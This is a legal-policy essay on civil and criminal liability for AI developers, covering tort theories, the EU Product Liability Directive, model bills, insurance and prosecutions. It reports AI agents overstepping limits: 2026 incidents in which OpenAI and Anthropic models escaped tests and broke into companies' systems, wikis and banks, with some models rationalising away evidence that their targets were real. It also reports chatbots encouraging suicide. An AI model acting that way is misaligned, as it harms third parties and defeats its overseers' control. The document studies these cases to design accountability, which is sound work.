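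The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main form of AI regulation. He treats AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the business that creates it. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much damage a tonne does, but nobody can price the risk of a training run that way. Courts can often trace an injury back to a particular model, so Weil would make the developer pay after harm occurs. He adds that a regulator can only require precautions that already exist, while a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to invent new ones.

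### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a common medicine, and he suffers liver damage.

If he sues for negligence, he has to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused his injury. If the developer skipped a test of medical answers, he also has to show that the test would probably have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. The developer can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

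Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But negligence seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent would probably get nothing from the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to model behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems. Nobody was physically hurt, so those companies might need this extension to recover damages from the developers.

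Product liability is about the product more than the company's conduct. The user must show that the model was defective and that the defect injured him. The defect would usually be in the model's design or a missing warning. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, such as a chatbot that checks doses against a medical database, which is close to a negligence test. Others ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect, which can be easier to prove. But product liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes. As Ramakrishnan points out, it would not apply if a thief stole an unreleased model or if a model escaped from a test, whereas negligence could apply to both.

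American law also recognises strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should put the development of frontier models in the same category. A claimant would then have to prove only that the model caused the injury and that the injury was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous.

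### Is a chatbot a product?

The first major ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia against Character Technologies, whose chatbots her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the Character.AI app was a product for the purpose of claims about defects in the app, rather than claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. In July she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to a presentation from George Mason University (2026). Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no appeal court has reviewed the ruling.

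Other courts have disagreed about whether software without AI is a product. A Missouri appeals court held that the Lyft ride-hailing app is one. A California trial court held that social media platforms are not, though it let negligence claims against them continue.

The cases against OpenAI concern safety testing more directly. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that Sam Altman moved up the launch of the underlying model, GPT-4o, to beat a Google release by one day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards. It also said that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which could make it harder for the family to prove that the chatbot caused his death.

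Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son filed another, alleging that ChatGPT had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him. Ramakrishnan, whose survey runs to mid-2026, reports no verdict in any of these cases. If one reaches trial, a jury may have to decide whether a week of testing was reasonable, which no American statute settles.

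Some legislators want to settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers under federal law. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A claimant could rely on a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty or strict liability, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. In Maryland, the General Assembly's bill *Civil Actions* (2026) would create similar claims.

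### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, among products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counts as a product.

The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could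 therefore help a claimant win compensation.

Another presumption covers complicated products. The user with liver damage might face excessive difficulty in proving why a model with billions of parameters gave him the wrong dose. If he does, but can show that a defect probably caused his injury, the court must presume what he can't prove unless the developer rebuts it. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can exclude it. It could become an important exception for AI, because the technology often surprises its developers.

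Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. If a model attacked a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other law, as would someone harmed by a model that its developer had never put on the market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's law therefore still governs negligence claims.

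### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large car. A developer that has done the standard tests could likewise escape liability even if releasing the model was a bad idea, because no known precaution would have made it safe.

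Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. A developer that told a jury it couldn't have predicted its model's behaviour would be admitting that it released something it didn't understand, and might have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. He doubts that proving causation is as hard as Weil believes, since courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

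Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence law is more flexible than Weil suggests, but his reply does not refute Weil's point about research. A company can meet a standard of reasonable care by using the best existing methods, so it gains little legal protection by inventing better ones.

The main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all of a model's harms, although the developer receives only part of its benefits. For example, a chatbot might tell 100,000 people what dose of a drug is safe, and one of them might use the answer to harm himself. Under strict liability, the developer might pay for that one case and earn almost nothing extra from the others, so it would make the chatbot refuse to answer. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil proposes subsidising useful AI to solve this problem. Ramakrishnan replies that a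 general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's choice, because the developer would get the money whether or not the chatbot answered.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, finds a similar problem in product liability. A developer that builds a filter for harmful content intends it to block all such content, so every failure departs from the developer's intention and counts as a malfunction, even if nobody could have built a better filter. He calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

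These objections are strong for everyday uses of AI. They are weaker against strict liability limited to catastrophes, because an occasional refusal does little harm compared with a catastrophe. Even then, Ramakrishnan argues, a model that finds security holes may help many defenders for every attacker, and strict liability would not take the benefit to defenders into account.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

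In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills, draft texts that any state legislature could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would impose the limited form of strict liability by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be liable for a model that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries could add up over 12 months and across all of a developer's models.

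If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek shares from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. The bill would exempt cloud providers, universities and businesses that only used the model, and it would stop developers from passing their liability on to customers by contract. The institute argues for dropping proof of fault because victims "can't prove what they can't see", and the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

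The other bill would make it easier to win smaller cases. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would declare frontier models products and treat their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else's substantial changes to the model caused the harm. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop it, how well the developer had protected it against theft and misuse, and whether testing before release was rigorous and independent enough. The EU's Code of Practice and California's safety frameworks cover the same subjects, but under this bill a court would judge after an injury whether the developer had done enough. Following a regulation or industry practice would not be a complete defence.

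OpenAI has backed legislation that would instead limit developers' liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), Illinois's SB 3444 would exempt a developer from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. The bill would therefore excuse ordinary carelessness in roughly the same catastrophes for which the institute wants to drop proof of fault.

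### A harm larger than the company

Compensation can't exceed what the defendant and its insurers are able to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer has assets of $50 billion. Then

expected harm = 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected payment = 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million.

A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth $1 billion to society but would save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. It would make the same choice if the possible harm were $10 trillion, because bankruptcy would still limit its losses to what it owns.

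Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. He gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Cost of programme | Remaining chance of harm | Expected payment under strict liability | Total cost under strict liability |
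|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the company picks the $10 million programme. Under negligence, if a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, a company that bought it would owe nothing. Its total cost would then be $50 million, so it would prefer that programme. But negligence would not lead it to buy the $200 million programme, even though that programme reduces the expected harm by $1.8 billion compared with the cheapest. Moving up from the cheapest programme can save the company at most $50 million in expected payments. For the same reason, negligence would not lead the larger developer to buy its $200 million precaution.

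The limit matters less for smaller catastrophes. If courts awarded $10 million for each of 100 deaths, the total would be $1 billion, which a company with $50 billion could pay. The institute's strict liability bill could therefore work as intended near its thresholds, but it does not require insurance or provide any other remedy for harms that would bankrupt the developer.

### Compulsory insurance

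Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model without either insurance or proof that it had enough capital of its own. In the example, if an insurer charged exactly its expected loss, $150 billion of cover would cost $150 million. The developer would also risk its own $50 billion, adding $50 million in expected payments, so the precaution would just pay for itself. With any more cover, the developer would have a reason to take the precaution.

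This depends on an insurer being willing to sell that much cover and able to tell whether the precaution works. Insurers would face the same shortage of reliable tests as a licensing agency. Having their own money at stake would give them a reason to be careful, but a model that no one would insure would in effect have failed a private licensing review.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues see such a cap as a possible reward for AI companies that adopt rigorous safety standards. Weil objects to the cap, which he says makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. He wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes because, although regulators know how to make a reactor safe, nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable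 model safe.

### Damages for a near miss

Weil also proposes collecting damages before any catastrophe happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. It injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that amount as punitive damages, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

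The punitive award would be 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards much above nine times the compensation are constitutional, and punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that these are formidable barriers and wants courts or legislatures to change the rules. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of an event that never happened. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

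The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. A company with $50 billion can pay at most that much each time, so it would bear the full risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe only if there were about 20 near misses for every such catastrophe. Weil also concedes, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would set the highest awards for the near misses that best predict a catastrophe.

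The break-ins of 2026 could plausibly count as near misses. The direct losses seem to have been modest, and a jury could reasonably ask how much harm the same behaviour might have done to a hospital or a power grid, though any particular figure would be much harder to defend.

### Tests a company would rather not run

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. A test that shows a model can help make a pathogen may later help a victim prove that the model caused an attack. It also proves that the company knew about the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test would have less evidence to hand over. Companies can present their testing as evidence of care, but Ramakrishnan thinks they still have an incentive not to test, and that this matters more for AI than for other industries because AI companies hold so much of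 the expertise.

Liability can even favour publishing a model's weights over the safer option of running the model on the developer's own servers. The developer's server logs may show that an attacker used the model, but if the weights are published, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the careless release against the developer, whereas strict liability does nothing to offset this advantage if the victims can't prove causation.

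The institute's product liability bill deals with part of the problem. A developer would have to keep its test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Poor testing would count towards a finding that the model was defective. Ramakrishnan suggests going further, with extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose harms or fail to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors whose company had no such evaluators could be personally liable.

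He nevertheless concludes that developers need rules set in advance, although in 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging.

The example of the $200 million precaution supports him. If a regulator required the precaution and reliably checked for it, a fine of slightly more than $200 million would make skipping it unprofitable, and a company with $50 billion could pay that. The fine works because the regulator can impose it when an inspector finds the precaution missing, whereas damages depend on a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small. The regulator would also have to know that this was the right precaution, and Weil is probably right that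 the developer would know first.

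## The case for criminal law

After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which made commercial sense for a smaller firm. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who researches liability for advanced AI, takes this as a sign that civil claims aren't enough. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues that damages only move money between two parties and don't address whether the conduct was wrong.

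A prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim would rather not. A conviction publicly condemns the company, and the court can then restrain it, for example by ordering it to withdraw a model. It can also put the company on probation and make it run a compliance programme under supervision. The punishment affects individuals as well as the company, because shareholders lose money and executives may lose their careers.

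Supporters add that the break-ins by OpenAI's models would have been crimes if a person had carried them out. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said that person would have committed a felony. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agreed that a person who knowingly broke into systems this way would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, but said the question is more complex when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

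### An intruder without a guilty mind

Most crimes require a wrongful act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. An AI agent can break into a computer, but it isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a crime. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. Prosecutors therefore have to find a person or company that is guilty.

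Courts can convict companies for crimes their staff commit. In the United States, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee, even a quite junior one, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law used to require an offence by someone who represented the company's "directing mind and will", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A 2023 act made an offence by a senior manager enough for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the new test to every offence from 29 June 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them, and reasonable procedures to prevent the offence are no defence for the company, according to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act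 2026*.

Suppose an engineer tells a model to break into a competitor's server to help her employer win a contract. In the United States, the employer is guilty too. In England, it is guilty under section 250 only if she is a senior manager or a senior manager took part in the offence. If the model breaks in without anyone telling it to, neither rule makes the employer guilty, because no human has committed the crime.

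Lawyers have suggested three ways to close this gap. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so a new offence could not apply to the break-ins of 2026, but they are a good test of what each proposal would cover.

### Treating the agent as an employee

According to Slabe, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis would extend the American rule to AI. A company would be responsible for an AI's acts, as it already is for an employee's, if it controls the AI and profits from its work. A court would infer the guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

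This might work against OpenAI. An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that around 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which looks more like a pattern than an isolated error. OpenAI could answer that it gained nothing from agents that cheated on its test. But American courts generally ask whether an employee meant to benefit the company, not whether the plan succeeded, and it isn't clear how they would apply that standard to an agent trying to get a high test score.

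Anthropic's case would be harder to prosecute because its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. A human security tester who sincerely believed that a real company was part of an exercise would have a good defence to a charge of intentional hacking, so a court that treated the model as an employee might have to acquit.

Slabe's main objection is that the rule ignores the company's precautions. If an agent got out, a company that had isolated its test systems and checked them daily would be as guilty as one that had done nothing. The safeguards might affect the sentence, but a law meant to improve safety should usually give a company more credit for them than that.

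### Extending computer-crime law to reckless developers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already has an offence of recklessly causing damage, in section 1030(a)(5)(B). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines how the act might apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must first have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at either company seems to have intended that.

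In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI and how its experiment differed from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He hadn't meant to do so much damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside a closed test. That difference probably protects OpenAI under the present act.

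The act works better when a company knows which sites its agent will access. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, and in March 2026 a federal district court granted an injunction against the agent. An earlier case had established that a platform can withdraw a company's permission to enter, even if users have shared their passwords with that company. According to Mondaq, no court had previously applied that rule to AI agents. The case was civil, but the act's criminal offences also depend on unauthorised access.

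Legislators could fill the gap by making it a crime to run an AI system recklessly if it breaks into someone else's computer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised this possibility for Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asked whether negligent release should also be an offence. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas a defendant can be negligent without noticing the risk.

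The choice between recklessness and negligence would matter a great deal in these cases. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show that someone understood the risk and carried on. One of OpenAI's teams saw warning signs before the attack, but its leaders didn't grasp what they meant. In 1987 an American appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew, but combining scattered facts doesn't prove that anyone consciously ignored a danger. Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access, so it was probably not reckless. It called its models reckless, but under this proposal the question would be whether the company was. An offence based on negligence might cover both companies, but it could also make a mistake in a test set-up a crime.

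### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe would make the company criminally liable for its own failure to prevent harm. He starts from section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, prosecutors must prove that an employee or other person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

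For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whatever the system "knew" or "intended";
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which would include using it internally.

The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe puts the burden on the company because the company has the evidence. The company would have to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard. Suppose a jury thinks it 60% likely that the precautions were inadequate. It would convict under Slabe's offence, because the company hasn't shown that its precautions were probably reasonable, but it would acquit if the prosecution had to prove inadequacy beyond reasonable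 doubt.

Slabe cites American precedents for separating the act from the fault in this way. In cases from 1943 and 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees, although officers who were powerless to prevent a violation had a defence. Slabe's proposal still goes further than its British model, because Section 199 requires somebody to have committed fraud, while the proposed offence requires only harm. Prosecutors would not have to fit an AI's conduct into the definition of a crime, but liability would depend more on the threshold and on the meaning of "reasonable".

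The threshold could determine whether the law covered the break-ins. According to the account in Schneier's post, the only customer content that OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets. A threshold as high as the one in California's SB 53 would exclude every known incident. To cover such incidents, a legislature would have to count unauthorised access as harm in itself or set a very low financial threshold.

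If the threshold were met, OpenAI would have to explain why its tests resumed after one of its teams saw the warning signs. Anthropic could say it had made an honest mistake, but prosecutors could answer that somebody should have tested the connection and that the company failed to notice the earliest intrusions for months. Anthropic's defence would probably be better than OpenAI's, though a court could reasonably reject both.

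If the offence requires a defendant to have both developed and deployed the system, it might cover no one in a case like the British AI Security Institute's test. The institute ran a Claude model that took unauthorised actions on the internet, but Anthropic had built it. The offence would not cover the institute, and it might not cover Anthropic unless supplying the model for testing counted as deployment. The same question would arise whenever a business builds an agent on another company's model. A statute would need to make each company responsible for the precautions it controls.

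Slabe's proposal fits the break-ins best of the three. Its test is whether the company took reasonable care, which is the main dispute in both cases, and it doesn't require a court to decide what an AI agent intended.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida began a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. It concerns a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised the man on weapons, ammunition, and where and when to find more people. Florida can charge anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, and prosecutors are examining whether that law covers OpenAI, according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*. They have subpoenaed the company's internal policies, its training materials and its records on handling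 threats of violence.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and hadn't encouraged anything illegal. It also said it had identified, after the shooting, an account probably belonging to the suspect and passed the information to the police. Later in April, Uthmeier widened the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had also used ChatGPT.

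In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime. A company that owns, controls or distributes the AI would be liable, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A court could impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, or suspend the company's business in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Without a special session, the legislature can't consider a bill before March 2027, and nobody had drafted one yet, according to Perry (2026), *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*.

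The criminal investigation was still open in September, and prosecutors were examining how much executives knew and what they intended. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI since then. The injunction it requested on 28 September is part of its separate civil case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

Arizona has also opened a criminal investigation. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said the investigation covered OpenAI and other AI companies she didn't name, and concerned the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had brought a civil suit against OpenAI over its safety procedures. Arizona's inquiry is closer than Florida's to the problem Slabe wants to solve, because it is about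 what agents did by themselves.

### The House of Lords and unsafe chatbots

Britain came closer to passing a criminal law on AI safety. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, persuaded the house to add a group of chatbot offences to the government's Crime and Policing Bill. She argued that parents had nowhere to turn when a chatbot harmed a child, because the police don't recognise a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue. She also thought civil enforcement was too weak, and told the house that the Online Safety Act had so far led to one fine, of £55,000 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

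One offence was to create or supply a chatbot that produced certain dangerous content, such as tactics for a terrorist attack. Another was to create or supply one without assessing the risk that it would produce such content. The second offence would have legally required testing, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, and could have applied even if the chatbot never harmed anyone. A company that found such a risk would also have had to take steps to reduce it before release. Other offences covered illegal content and content harmful to children.

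Directors and managers who consented to an offence would have been guilty alongside the company. The amendments, printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, included a defence for testing a chatbot to check that it complied with the law. A company could also defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and given users a way to report dangerous content.

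The House of Commons rejected the amendments on 14 April. The minister, Sarah Jones, said that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots. The government preferred a power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. This power would also apply to foreign companies and cover image generators and AI toys that Kidron's offences did not. The Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage objected that this approach focused on removing illegal content afterwards. According to Parallel Parliament, she said that nobody waits for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features.

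The Commons proposed replacing the offences with a requirement that the government report by 31 December 2026 on its progress towards regulations, unless it had published draft regulations by then. Kidron called this "process not action" and asked the Lords to insist on her amendments. The Lords refused by 121 votes to 115 on 16 April, according to UK Parliament. The bill became law on 29 April without her amendments.

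The final act creates offences for AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these apply to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. So Parliament was willing to criminalise tools made for an illegal purpose, but not the careless supply of a general chatbot.

### Vague duties and rare convictions

People should be able to tell in advance what conduct could send them to prison. A duty to take "reasonable precautions" gives an AI developer little guidance when experts disagree about how to test a model. Florida's proposal is vaguer still. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted that Uthmeier's office hadn't released the full legislative language. Kidron's amendments were detailed, but one required a companion chatbot to suggest that its relationship with the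 user should exclude others, apparently the reverse of what she intended. Supporters can fairly reply that juries already judge carelessness in manslaughter cases, and that official guidance can explain what a reasonable company does. But somebody has to write that guidance before prosecutors use the offence.

When a user commits the crime, American prosecutors who want to convict the company of aiding and abetting usually have to prove that it acted with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two earlier prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution adverts and coached advertisers on avoiding the site's moderation, and several pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it served them like any other customer. Prosecutors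 dropped the case four days into the trial.

ChatGPT looks more like FedEx, since it answers hundreds of millions of people and OpenAI didn't design it for killers. Florida's theory therefore seems weak unless the subpoenaed records show much more than carelessness. Slabe's offence would avoid the question of purpose by covering harm that a system materially assists. Prosecutors would still have to show that the answers made a material difference, which is hard if the user could have found the same facts with a search engine. This objection hardly applies to the break-ins of 2026, because no user chose to attack the victims.

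Criminal penalties might also discourage useful work. Slabe answers that a careful company would have a defence, and he rejects strict criminal liability partly because it would punish careful and careless companies alike. But he says less about safety research. Anthropic found its intrusions only because it searched its own records. A company might not search if it expected to be prosecuted for what it found. A statute could reduce that risk by protecting properly isolated tests, as Kidron's did for compliance testing, and by counting a prompt report to the victim in the company's favour.

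Convictions would probably be rare. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The Arizona case is the more worrying precedent for AI, because a prosecutor who can't prove a case against the company may instead charge a junior employee who was on duty.

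Slabe accepts that convictions would be rare and says the aim is to change how companies behave. British bribery law, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery, provides some support for this. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £497 million to suspend a prosecution that included this offence. A company may therefore pay a large sum without being convicted, though such an agreement provides less of the public condemnation that Slabe wants.

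### Lying to a regulator

Criminal law can also support regulatory duties without a general offence of unsafe development. Suppose a statute requires a developer to report the results of its safety tests, and an executive signs a report saying that the model passed, knowing that it failed. The executive has committed the wrongful act with a guilty mind, so a court needn't ask what the model intended or whether the tests were good enough.

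Some criminal penalties for lying to regulators already exist. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, and that would cover reports to the Department of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act. In Britain, the Online Safety Act makes it an offence to give the regulator false information in response to its formal demands. California's SB 53, by contrast, imposes only a civil penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk. California could add a criminal penalty for deliberate lies and leave honest mistakes to the civil courts. In the EU, member states would mostly make that choice, because the Union has only limited power to require criminal offences.

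Legislators can also make it a crime to deliberately omit a required precaution. Slabe cites the federal offence of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, a failure central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. According to Osborne Clarke, people who fail to comply with Britain's new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours face personal criminal liability. A similar law for AI could punish a manager who knowingly skipped a test the law required before release.

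These offences would have done little about the break-ins. They also depend on a clear duty to report or to test. OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki before outsiders revealed it. Its silence would have been a reporting offence only if a law had required it to report the episode.

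## Whether the law reaches training, testing and internal use

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and the model that contributed most to it was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Many of the duties described so far begin only when a company puts a product on the market. Under such a law, a developer might train a model, test it and use it internally without having to assess its safety or report incidents to anyone.

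Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers should pay more attention to the period before a model is released. They expect developers to use their best models first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The gap between internal and public models could widen if companies use AI to speed up their research. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

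Product laws start to apply when a product is put on the market because a prototype has no customers to protect, and a regulator that supervised every experiment would slow research down. These reasons hold for a prototype that stays in the laboratory, but they are weaker for an agent that might get onto the internet, because it can harm people who have never bought anything from its developer.

### The literal reading of the AI Act

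Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU's AI Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, but it applies to providers of general-purpose models only if they place the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, so a developer that builds a recruitment tool for its Dublin office has put that tool into service. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

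Other provisions support the literal reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under recital 97, the duties for models should apply once the models are on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape would hardly fit that definition.

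On this reading, the Act did not apply to OpenAI's prototype at all.

### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the question is open but thinks the Act covers most internal use. He finds four possible routes for AI systems:

- A developer that lets its staff in the EU use an internal system has put it into service for its own use.
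- "Placing on the market" could include any use in a business context, including the developer's own business. Pistillo concedes that this would leave little difference between the two triggers.
- Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority. An American developer's staff in Paris could therefore bring it under the Act by using an internal coding agent.
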